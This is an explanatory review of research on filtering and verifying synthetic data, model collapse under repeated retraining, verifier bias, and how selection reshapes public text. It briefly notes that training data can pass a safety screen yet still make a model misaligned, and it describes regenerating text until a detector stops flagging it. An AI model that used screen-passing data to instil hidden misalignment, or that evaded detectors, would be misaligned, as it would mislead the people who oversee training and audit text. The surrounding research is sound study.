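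Inspecting the selected texts may not reveal every trait a model would learn from them. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

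## Does filtering prevent model collapse over repeated rounds of training?

Filtering can prevent collapse if the verifier supplies reliable information that the model lacks. Repeated selection also moves a model toward the outputs that the verifier or scorer favors, including those it favors by mistake. Most of the evidence is theorems about models far simpler than language models, and the few tests of repeatedly retrained language models gave mixed results.

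### Collapse without selection

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that training indiscriminately on generated content causes irreversible defects in the resulting models, which they call model collapse. Each generation's output pollutes the next one's training data, so the next model learns a distorted picture of reality. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list three errors that build up from one generation to the next, which arise because each sample of data is finite, the model can't represent the data exactly, and training is imperfect.

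Finite samples are enough to cause collapse, even without any selection. Suppose that in the A, B, C example each new model trains only on 100 answers from the previous one and reproduces their frequencies exactly. By chance, C might make up 2 of those answers instead of the expected 5. The next batch of 100 would then contain no C at all 13% of the time, and an answer that is missing from one batch can never return. On average, the chance that two answers drawn from the same model differ falls from 45% at the start to 16% after 100 rounds. Eventually only one answer is left, which is A with probability 70%, B with probability 25% and C with probability 5%.

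Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that models avoid collapse if each round adds generated data to the earlier data instead of replacing it, according to Liu and Han's summary in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026). In the example, when each batch replaces the last, every batch adds about the same amount of random error, so the total keeps growing. When the data accumulates, the second batch is half of the data and the third is a third, so their errors add 1/4 and 1/9 as much variance as the first batch did. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds follow. Liu and Han add that later work found a slow decline when each model trains on only a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data.

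Researchers define collapse differently. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any case where a model trained on generated data does worse than the model that generated it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it when a model's error ends up higher than it was at the start. A model can avoid collapse under both definitions and still lose most of its variety. Yi and colleagues also point out that accumulating data only keeps the error within limits. Lasting improvement needs outside information, which a verifier can supply.

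### Repeated best-of-n sampling

If each model learns its selected data exactly, the candidate counts multiply from round to round, as they do in repeated distillation. The formula for best-of-n shows why. If one draw from the original model scores no higher than text y with probability F(y), one draw from a model trained on the winners does so with probability F(y)^n. The best of n draws from the new model therefore scores no higher than y with probability

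(F(y)^n)^n = F(y)^(n²)

After t rounds the exponent is n^t, so t rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^t. Three rounds of best-of-4 therefore equal one round of best-of-64. In the A, B, C example, the right answer's share rises from 5% to 19% after one round, 56% after two and 96% after three.

Ten rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to taking the best of about a million draws from the original model. If the original model wrote the highest-scoring text once in a million attempts, the tenth model would write it 65% of the time. In practice, such a text would probably drop out of the training data before then, because it makes up at most 4 in a million of the first round's winners, and a set of 100,000 examples would include it only about a third of the time.

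The scorer's errors compound too. In the rare-bonus example, the gain in quality peaks after three or four rounds of best-of-4 and is less than half its peak after six, while the score rises every round.

### Repeated checks by the same verifier

The benefit of filtering doesn't build up over repeated rounds if the verifier always gives the same text the same verdict, as a proof checker or a reliable test suite does. After the first round, a model that learns the accepted texts exactly writes only texts that pass, so a second round removes nothing, and any wrong texts the verifier accepted the first time remain.

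The result is different if each verdict is an independent judgment, as it might be with a new human reviewer every time. The table shows how often the trained model is right with the earlier verifier, which accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones.

| Rounds of filtering and training | Same verdict every time | Independent verdict every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
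| 2 | 72% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 72% | 99.98% |

In the second column, 2% of wrong texts always pass. In the third, every wrong text has a 2% chance of passing in each round, so each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 50. Human reviewers often share misconceptions, so a real panel would probably fall between the two.

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) prove in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* that if a model reviews its own output and gives the same acceptance score to everything it is likely to write, training on the accepted texts is identical to training without a filter.

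Real training is never exact, so each new model makes some new mistakes. A fixed verifier still helps remove these, which can keep quality from falling even after the verifier has stopped improving it. But a model can also learn what the verifier's false positives have in common and write more of them.

### How accurate the verifier has to be

Feng and colleagues worked out when an imperfect verifier is good enough for a single round of training. In their theoretical model, a generator assigns one of two labels to each item, a verifier accepts or rejects each label, and a simple classifier trains on the accepted ones. Suppose the generator is wrong with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share φ of right labels and a share ψ of wrong ones. Right labels outnumber wrong ones in the training data if

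(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ

which is the same as

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

They call the value on the right the breakdown point. They prove that, with unlimited data, the trained classifier is always correct if the generator's error rate is below this point and always wrong if it is above. The breakdown point is 50% without a verifier and 98% with one that accepts every correct label and 2% of wrong ones.

The classifier can tolerate more wrong labels than the language model in the earlier arithmetic. It always returns the more likely label, so it needs only a bare majority of labels to be right. A language model that samples its answers also reproduces the minority answers, and in the A, B, C example it would still be wrong 28% of the time.

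Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use. They trained it on 200,000 examples to estimate the eigenvalues of matrices, which are numbers that a program can calculate exactly. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of matrices. When they considered 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that close for 60% of matrices. The candidate that the model rated most probable was that close for only 19%, so the model's own ratings often missed good answers that it had produced.

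They then trained new transformers on up to 10 million generated answers. Without a verifier, the new model did worse than the one that generated its data, but accuracy nearly doubled with a perfect verifier. The new model overtook the old one at a breakdown point of about 65%, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts every right answer and rejects a little under half of the wrong ones.

In the other test, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of a large set of news articles and human summaries. The model then summarized all the articles, and the researchers trained copies of Llama 2 on different selections of those summaries. They scored each copy by how many words its summaries shared with the human ones. The copy trained on the eighth of the generated summaries that best matched the human ones scored higher than a model trained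 on the whole human set. This selection used the human summary of every article, so it would not be possible where none exist.

Choosing the summaries to which Llama 2 itself assigned the highest probability also produced a model better than the original. Choosing with Llama 3 worked no better than choosing at random, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries. A model that writes better text is not always better at selecting another model's text. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 did well because it favored examples that were easy to learn from, and because it could choose among articles not in its original training set. Both experiments covered only one round, so they don't show what happens when the trained model generates the next batch.

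### What a biased verifier does over many rounds

Yi and colleagues studied repeated rounds of training with linear regression, which predicts a number y by multiplying each of several inputs x by a coefficient and adding the results. They first estimate the coefficients from a small set of real data, the only real data they use. In every later round, the current model generates values of y with some random noise, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and they fit the next model to the accepted values.

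The verifier has its own belief about the coefficients, θc, and accepts a value that is close enough to what this belief predicts:

|y − x·θc| ≤ r × |x| + σc

Here r sets how strict the verifier is, and σc allows for noise. The verifier never reveals θc. It only answers yes or no.

In one round, rejecting values that disagree with the verifier reduces the random error that the model inherited from its small real sample, but adds bias if θc is wrong. The round improves the model when enough samples are accepted and the drop in random error outweighs the new bias.

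Over many rounds, the bias dominates. Each round brings the estimate closer to θc, and Yi and colleagues prove that it converges on θc regardless of the real data, provided the accepted samples keep getting larger. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

A single coefficient is enough to show the pattern. Suppose its true value is 10, and the first estimate is right on average with a standard deviation of 2. Each round moves the estimate a fifth of the way toward the verifier's belief, with enough samples that new noise is negligible. The table shows the average squared error.

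| Rounds | Verifier believes 10 | Verifier believes 11 | Verifier believes 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| 20 | under 0.01 | 1.0 | 8.8 |

After one round, the three verifiers look almost equally good. Even the worst improves the model for two rounds before making it much worse than it was at the start, so a short trial of repeated filtering can look successful with a verifier that would eventually harm the model. The mildly biased verifier leaves the model better than real data alone did, though slightly worse than it was at round seven.

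Yi and colleagues also tried the method on images. They trained a generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, then retrained it on its own output for 40 rounds. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and they kept the 10% of each digit's images that it rated most realistic. They measured quality with FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones and is lower when the two are more alike. Their best generator reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a filter, the images degraded badly.

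That verifier had been trained on all 60,000 real images, so its filtering passed on information from data that the generator had not been trained on. Verifiers trained on fewer real images led to smaller gains, and some to an early plateau or a decline. Even the strongest verifier reduced variety by rejecting too many of the images that were hard for the generator to make. Keeping a fixed share of each digit at least stopped the easy digits from crowding out the rest.

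A verifier that covers only part of the subject can reduce variety more. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organizations that hold little data and check generated examples only against that data. In its analysis, this selection removes the diversity that repeated training needs, and diversity declines toward collapse at a power-law rate.

An exact verifier has limits too. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyzes linear regression with a verifier that has access to the true answer and accepts any value within a set threshold of it. If the generated values vary too little, the verifier mostly accepts values that the model already fits well, so the next model learns little. Adding some noise, much as a higher temperature does for a language model, can therefore reduce the final error. If the threshold is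 tight compared with the noise, the original error shrinks by a constant factor each round. But a tighter threshold leaves fewer examples, and when training updates only some of the model's parameters, one that is too tight can increase the error.

### When people choose what to keep

People also filter outputs when they post only their favorites. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. A user picks one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects only the enlarged pictures.

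In one theoretical model, a user sees K outputs and picks each one with probability proportional to e^r, where the reward r measures how much people like that output. Unlike in best-of-K, the user sometimes picks an output with a lower reward. If K is large and the next model learns the choices exactly, one round multiplies the probability of each output by e^r and rescales the results to add up to one. After t rounds, the multiplier is e^(t × r). This gives the same tilted distribution as the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, where the penalty's weight τ equals 1/t. Users who share their favorites can therefore have the same effect as a long run of reinforcement learning, without anyone training a reward model.

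If A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the share of C rises from 5% to 21% after one round, 78% after three and 97% after five.

For large K, the average of e^r rises in each round by exactly

variance of e^r / average of e^r

Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar lower limit for any K of two or more, if the reward has an upper limit. The more the outputs differ in reward, the faster the average improves. But selection reduces those differences, so the gains shrink as the model converges on the outputs with the highest reward.

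Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their relative proportions. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model can in theory keep all its different correct outputs. A finely graded reward leaves very few outputs tied at the top, so it eliminates many more of them.

They tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. The reward came from a program that classifies images. In one test, the reward was the program's estimate of how likely an image was to show an airplane, and within ten rounds nearly all the output was airplanes. In another, the reward was the program's confidence in its classification, whatever the class. Although nobody had chosen a class to favor, the classes still became increasingly unequal, because the program's confidence was higher for some than for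 others.

### What real data adds

Adding real data in every round limits how far selection can move the model. Suppose a share s of each training set consists of selected outputs and the rest comes from a fixed set of reference data. Selecting one of K outputs can make any text at most K times as likely. If M is the most that any text's probability can grow over all rounds, compared with the reference data, then M is at most

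(1 − s) + s × K × M

which gives

M ≤ (1 − s) / (1 − sK)

as long as s is less than 1/K. The KL divergence from the reference data can't exceed ln M. This is the same limit that Ferbach and colleagues prove, written in terms of the synthetic share. When users choose among four outputs, it applies only if less than a quarter of the training data is synthetic. The argument holds for best-of-n as well.

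The next table shows where the A, B, C example settles after many rounds of best-of-4, if the reference data keep the original proportions.

| Reference data in each round | A (wrong) | B (wrong, but better) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 80% | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| 50% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Here the reference data preserve variety by preserving wrong answers, which also limits the improvement. Reference data are more useful when they are better than the model's output or when the scorer is unreliable. In the CIFAR-10 test that used the program's confidence as the reward, Ferbach and colleagues found that when two thirds of the images in the mix were real, the ten classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

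### Changing tastes and several models

Ferbach and colleagues assume that people's preferences stay the same. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users' tastes shift slightly after each round toward the typical output of the latest model. Without real data, any one output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough share and users already lean toward it. The final result then depends on users' initial tastes, and people who have come to like the winning output may not notice that anything is missing.

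In experiments with CIFAR-10, airplanes grew from about 10% of the output to over 95% within 20 rounds when users initially preferred them. An initial preference for cats made cats dominate instead. When real images made up 90% of each training set, the classes stayed close to equal whichever class users initially preferred.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough real data, training leads to the same outcome whatever the starting point. With the settings of their own experiment, however, the proof applies only if synthetic images make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the stability they observed experimentally with 10%.

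The choice of real data matters as well as the amount. The goal in one experiment was for frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. When half of the training data was real, with equal numbers of real images from every class, all four fell short. When only a third was real, but the mix of real images was chosen for this goal, all four passed 8%.

Models also train on one another's output. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analyze a network in which each model learns from its own real data and from the other models, without any selection. Suppose four models each take half of their training data from an equal mix of all four models' output. If they learn this data exactly, the differences between their average outputs settle at half the differences between their real datasets. Mixing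 alone therefore makes models more alike, even if each always keeps its own real data. In tests with four image generators, more synthetic data and denser connections generally made the models more alike. The exception was models that trained only on themselves, which drifted apart as their quality fell.

### Repeated rounds with language models

Yi and colleagues ran 15 rounds of filtering and retraining on SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter language model. They first fine-tuned it on an eighth of a dataset of news articles paired with human summaries. In each round, the model summarized all the articles in the training set, and they retrained it on the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. Its scores on new articles rose for several rounds and then leveled off, as the theory predicts.

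The filter improved the model, but the scores stayed around their starting level without it, so there was no collapse to prevent. The filter also relied on human summaries throughout, so the experiment doesn't test a verifier that has to judge new text without a reference answer.

Song and colleagues did see a collapse. They retrained four code models for five rounds, each time on 5,000 programs that the current model had written. They compared training without a filter, external filters based on fixed rules, and self-review, in which the model judged its own programs. One external filter kept programs that compiled, meaning that Python found no syntax errors. Another rejected very short or repetitive programs. Self-review kept either the quarter of programs to which the model assigned the highest probability or the quarter it rated highest. The table shows the share of HumanEval+ tasks solved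 in a single attempt, using the better filter of each kind.

| Model | Before retraining | No filter | External rule | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

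Every model lost more than a third of its original score, whichever filter it used. On MBPP+, the other main set of tasks, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better without a filter than with either filter in the table.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external verification. Their theory supports the warning about self-review, and so does their observation that a model's ratings of its own programs rose while fewer of the programs were correct. But the scores don't show that external checks are better. Self-review ended with higher HumanEval+ scores than the external rules for three of the four models, and neither method prevented the decline.

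The external rules were also weak and accepted many wrong programs, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check raised the share of fifth-round training programs that ran successfully from 33% to 90%, yet the model lost about three quarters of its original score. The experiment shows that checking form doesn't preserve correctness, but not whether good unit tests would. It also added no new human-written code, which might have slowed the decline.

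Liu and Han measured the effect of human text, though without any selection. Eight open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters wrote texts into a shared pool. Each model then trained on the whole pool, starting again from its original weights, and wrote texts for the next generation. After five generations, common function words such as "the" and "of" had fallen from 211 to 78 per thousand words, and the texts often ended in chains of loosely related words. At least 94% of each model's four-word sequences were still distinct, so a test based only on repeated phrases would have missed the change.

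After five generations, the models were about 0.7 generations behind a comparison run when fresh human text replaced a quarter of the pool, and 1.7 generations behind when it replaced half. They were still drifting toward the same style, but more slowly. According to the theorems about real data, this drift should eventually stop, but five generations are too few to show whether it would.

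## How does selection change the public record of text?

Selection makes some of a model's texts far more common in public than in the model's unfiltered output, and keeps others from being published. Several people and programs select in turn, and the effects of their choices multiply. Researchers have measured how much public text shows signs of AI authorship, but not how much selection that text went through.

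### From a draft to a training set

A generated text can go through four stages of selection on its way to a training set. A program may pick it from several candidates before anyone sees it. A person then decides whether to post it, and a platform's ranking affects how many people read, copy or link to it. Later, the training set's developers remove duplicates and pages that seem poor. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, describes all four as filters on the public record but doesn't measure how strong each one is.

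If a₁ to a₄ are the chances that a text survives each stage, its share of the final collection is proportional to

p(text) × a₁ × a₂ × a₃ × a₄

Small preferences can compound when text passes through several stages of selection. If half of a model's drafts are confident and half are hedged, and a confident draft is 1.5 times as likely to survive each stage, the confident share rises from 50% to 60% after one stage, then to 69%, 77% and 84%. Someone who studied any single stage would find only a mild preference. One stage can also counteract another, as when an editor cuts the overconfident claims that a reward model favored.

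The record that people read differs from the record that models learn from. Ranking can put one post in front of a million readers, but the post is still one document after deduplication. An article behind a paywall may have many readers yet never enter a public web archive.

Quality filters can unintentionally raise or lower the share of generated text in a training set. If AI wrote 10% of the pages in a crawl, and a filter keeps 20% of those pages and 10% of the others, perhaps because it rewards tidy grammar, the AI share of the training set is 18%. If the two rates are swapped, the share is 5%. Riis's theory doesn't provide these rates for real filters, and the web surveys described below cover published pages but not filtered training sets.

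Generated text can also influence later writing without retraining. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) separate four steps: a model generates a phrase, people select it, others adopt it, and institutions keep using it. They argue that this social process comes before the technical one because it determines what future training sets will contain. One preprint they cite found that words typical of language models have become more common in unscripted speech. Their own work is a conceptual framework, more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating the size of the effect.

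### How much public text shows signs of AI

About one in ten English-language web pages showed significant signs of AI authorship in July 2026, according to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The Pew Research Center researchers drew 10,000 pages at random from each of 49 crawls made between January 2021 and July 2026 by Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive. They ran the text of all 490,000 pages through Open Pangram, a model that looks for statistical differences between human and AI writing.

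Open Pangram scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the researchers counted any page that scored at least 0.2. The count therefore includes pages that a person wrote and a model substantially edited.

Pew Research Center reports in the same study's methodology that the detector flagged about 1% of pages even before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most of those were probably false positives. If the detector still wrongly flags 1% of human pages, such errors account for about 0.9 of the 10 percentage points. They have little effect on the total but a large effect on the lowest figures, such as those for government sites.

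The researchers also ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with Open Pangram on 96% of them. Both detectors pass most pages, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61. If both flagged the same number of pages, these figures imply that more than a third of the pages flagged by one detector were not flagged by the other. Such a tool can track a trend across thousands of pages but can't establish who wrote a particular one. The similar totals from the two detectors are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers chose the 0.2 cutoff to bring Open Pangram's results close to the commercial detector's.

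In the first half of 2026, the share was 9.4% for .com addresses, 4.6% for .org, 1.0% for .edu and 0.8% for .gov. The lower shares could partly reflect stricter review before publication, older pages or less reason to produce text in bulk.

Pages written before ChatGPT's release lower the overall figure. Among pages dated after the release, 35% showed signs of AI. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a date in their code, so the 35% figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages. Dated pages, such as news and blog posts, also may not represent the rest.

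Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found the same percentage with a different method in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. The team, from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford, sampled newly published websites for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They ran a detector on the longest paragraph of each page's earliest archived copy, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classified roughly 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

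The match between the two studies is partly a coincidence, because Dolezal and colleagues measured what was new in a given month of 2025, while the Pew figure covers everything dated from late 2022 to July 2026. Both teams also used Pangram's detectors, so a weakness shared by those detectors would affect both results. However, Dolezal and colleagues chose theirs after comparing four, and it made no errors on their test passages of more than 50 words.

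Estimates for particular kinds of writing are older and mostly lower. Liapis and Panagopoulos collect several from 2024: at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts, about 14% of the text in United Nations press releases, and up to 24% in corporate ones.

### What has changed in the text

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web changed as the AI share rose. They measured several properties of each monthly sample and correlated them with that month's AI share:

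| Property | Measure | Correlation with AI share | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | How close pages are in an embedding, a numerical representation of meaning | +0.47 | Yes |
| Positive tone | Share of pages that a sentiment model rates positive | +0.56 | Yes |
| Factual errors | Share of checked claims that people found to be false | −0.19 | No |
| Similarity of style | Overlap in three-character sequences | +0.24 | No |

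The AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages were. The absolute difference was small, with an average similarity of 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for the rest, on a scale where texts with identical embeddings score 1. The gap in tone was much larger, with an average positivity score of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the others.

The study could easily have missed a moderate change in accuracy or style, because with about 33 months of data, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.34 to count as significant. Three-character sequences are also a crude measure of style, because two pages can share a dull, uniform voice while using different words. Still, 83% of the US adults surveyed leaned toward agreeing that individual styles were disappearing, and the data give that belief little support.

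The significant correlations could be coincidental, because the AI share rose over the period and would correlate with anything else that rose steadily. Comparing AI and human pages directly avoids this problem, but the two groups may cover different subjects. If people mostly use AI for product pages, for example, those pages will be cheerful and similar to each other regardless of who writes them.

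Bestvater and colleagues counted certain wording habits on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words, averaged over the first half of each year.

| Habit | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 46.3 | 55.5 |
| Words AI favors, such as "delve" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" and similar | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

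These habits spread at different times. The favored words had more than doubled in frequency by early 2024 and then leveled off, although the AI share of .com pages more than doubled again over the next two years. Em dashes became more common only later. Newer models may have different habits, or writers may have learned to remove words that reveal AI use. The earliest figures are the least reliable, because few pages in the first crawls of 2023 had appeared since ChatGPT's release.

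None of this shows how much selection took place. A detector's score doesn't indicate whether a text was a first draft posted unread or the best of 64 candidates. A narrower range of meaning and a more positive tone could come from a scorer that prefers agreeable answers, from people who post only what pleases them, from the model's ordinary habits, or from what people ask it to write. Researchers would need the discarded candidates as well as the published text to separate these causes.

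A writer can also use a detector for verifier-based filtering, by regenerating a text until the detector fails to flag it. If the detector catches 95% of a model's drafts, this takes 20 attempts on average. A survey that uses the same detector would count the published text as human writing.

### Similarity before anyone selects

Models' answers can resemble one another even when nobody has chosen among them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82, and sometimes shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases.

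As a reference for the scale, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. That baseline is too low for a fair comparison, because any two answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and found that between 20% and 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but much of the measured effect comes from answering the same request. Neither team collected human answers, which might also be alike.

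In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. Results from Schaeffer and colleagues partly support this. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, they found one dominant image and many rare ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, and the rest used pickpockets, glaciers, candles and other images.

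Selection can change how varied published text is when models sometimes produce rare ideas. Among answers that committed to a single metaphor, 85% used a river. Eight random draws from that pool would include at least one other image about 73% of the time. An editor who preferred the rarer images could therefore publish a more varied collection than the models wrote, while one who preferred rivers would publish a less varied one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity.

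Automatic scorers are poorly suited to preserving minority tastes. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers, and found that reward models and models used as judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. Even a perfect scorer would fail minority tastes, because it gives each text one score for all readers. If 13 of 25 readers prefer one draft and 12 another, best-of-2 publishes the first draft every time.

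### Typical text and text that meets a standard

Riis offers a theory of what happens when later writers learn from text that earlier writers chose to publish. The theory uses n-gram models, which predict the next word by counting which words followed the previous n − 1 words in a collection of text. A trigram model, for example, uses the previous two words. These models are far simpler than current language models, but mathematicians can calculate their behavior exactly.

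One force in the theory is drift, the random loss of rare forms that can also cause model collapse. If a word makes up a share p of the text and a model writes M new words independently, the chance that the word never appears is

(1 − p)^M

A word that appears once on average has a 37% chance of disappearing in one round. Each word's expected share stays the same, so drift doesn't favor common words on average.

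Phrases disappear faster than words when generated text replaces the original. Riis trained trigram models on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin and replaced each collection with generated text 12 times. Between 41% and 47% of the distinct words survived, but 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences did. When generated text replaced a quarter of the collection each time, 83% to 86% of the words and 66% to 72% of the sequences survived.

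When a model has lost a sequence, it falls back on a shorter context. After "Sherlock Holmes", it might have to use a word that followed any "Holmes", so the text is fluent but more generic. Drift can also remove mistakes. When Riis added rare misspellings to Austen's text, repeated training reduced them but also removed rare correct words.

The effect of selection on the public record depends on the rule for publishing. Under what Riis calls descriptive publication, writers publish text that reflects what the record already contains. Under normative publication, they favor text that meets a standard, such as correctness, quality or novelty. The standard can be a unit test, an experiment or the rules of logic.

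The difference shows up in a tiny language where every text is a letter, two dashes and the same letter again. The original collection contains equal numbers of A––A and B––B. A trigram model predicts the last letter from only the two dashes before it, so the first letter has no effect on the prediction. The model generates A––A, A––B, B––A and B––B equally often.

| Publishing rule | Texts that follow the matching rule |
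|---|---|
| Original collection | 100% |
| Publish everything | 50% |
| Make matching texts four times as likely to be published | 80% |
| Publish only matching texts | 100% |

These shares stay the same however many rounds follow. If writers publish everything, the matching rule disappears after one round, and a better model with a longer memory couldn't learn it from the new collection. If they publish only matching texts, the better model can learn the rule even though the model that wrote the texts never could. The check has to operate in every round to preserve the rule.

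Riis proves general versions of both results. Under descriptive publication, a stable collection contains no structure beyond what the short-memory model can reproduce, so looking further ahead gains nothing. Riis calls such a collection shallow. Under certain normative rules, the stable collection keeps deeper structure. The KL divergence between that collection and the short-memory model's imitation of it stays above zero, and can reach at most

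L × log₂ s bits

where L is the number of extra symbols that the writer looks ahead and s is the number of possible symbols. In the tiny language, with one extra symbol and three possibilities, the limit is 1.58 bits. Publishing only matching texts produces a gap of 1 bit, and publishing everything produces none.

The earlier result about training on accepted answers applied to one developer's dataset. A third theorem extends it to everything that people publish. Later models learn the probabilities in the public record and have no access to the unpublished drafts.

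Selecting text by a standard doesn't guarantee variety. In another test on Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis favored words that kept the model within familiar two-word contexts for several more steps. The model went longer without falling back on shorter contexts, but its text became more repetitive. Riis also warns that in open-ended prose, selection may only reinforce existing social or editorial preferences. Patterns can stay in the record because they pass a code test or because they suit an editor's taste, but only the test gives a reason to think they are correct.

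The theory has large gaps as a description of the web. Current language models can use thousands of earlier words, so they don't forget a first letter after two dashes. They can also write combinations of words that never appeared in their training data, so losses are less permanent. The theorem about standards applies to soft rules that shift probabilities gradually, and Riis doesn't claim the same stability for every strict filter. The experiments on novels illustrate the mathematics but don't test it on real platforms. The safest conclusion is that no learner can recover from the public record a distinction that publication has erased from it.

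### What disappears with the failed attempts

Published text usually includes the finished result and leaves out the failed attempts. Riis argues that this can help someone who wants to reproduce a proof, a working program or a polished explanation, because dead ends would get in the way. But it can harm someone who wants to learn debugging, proof search or scientific exploration, where a failed attempt may be the most informative part.

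A record that contains only successes can't show how often a method fails. Suppose method X solved 30 problems in 40 attempts, while method Y solved 30 in 3,000. If only the solutions are published, the two methods look equally good. A model trained on those solutions would use each method half the time and succeed on about 38% of similar problems. If it were also trained on the failures, it could choose X and succeed on 75%.

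Records of failed attempts also show how to recover from mistakes. Readers can't tell from a corrected program what the error message was, which explanation the programmer tried first or what ruled it out. There is some evidence that models can use this information. As described earlier, Deng and colleagues got better results from training on wrong solutions joined to a correct one than from training on correct solutions alone.

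Selection makes it harder for human readers to judge how difficult a problem was and how reliably the model solves it. A clean derivation looks the same whether the model produces it every time or once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who has read many such derivations may trust the next unselected answer too much. Readers also can't see which tempting approaches failed, and may spend weeks repeating one of them.

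Human authors have always left out most of their failures, but a person who spends months on a failed proof remembers it and can warn a student or return to the idea later. When a program rejects 999 candidates, perhaps nobody has read them. The company that ran the model can keep them and train on them, so information missing from the public record may survive in a private one.

Publishing every failed candidate would give readers more text than they could read, and most of it would be uninformative. A short account of the approaches tried, with the number of attempts and the usual point of failure, would take little effort and preserve much of what is useful in the failures.

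### The case of mathematics

Mathematics has an unusually clear standard for publication, because a proof has to be valid. In Riis's terms, this is normative selection, and it should protect the record better than selecting for popularity does. Many mathematicians still worry about what AI is doing to their field, because they want more from a proof than validity.

Abrishami's analysis for Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of papers on the preprint server arXiv that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Part of the increase may reflect greater willingness to disclose AI use. In August, 6% of papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

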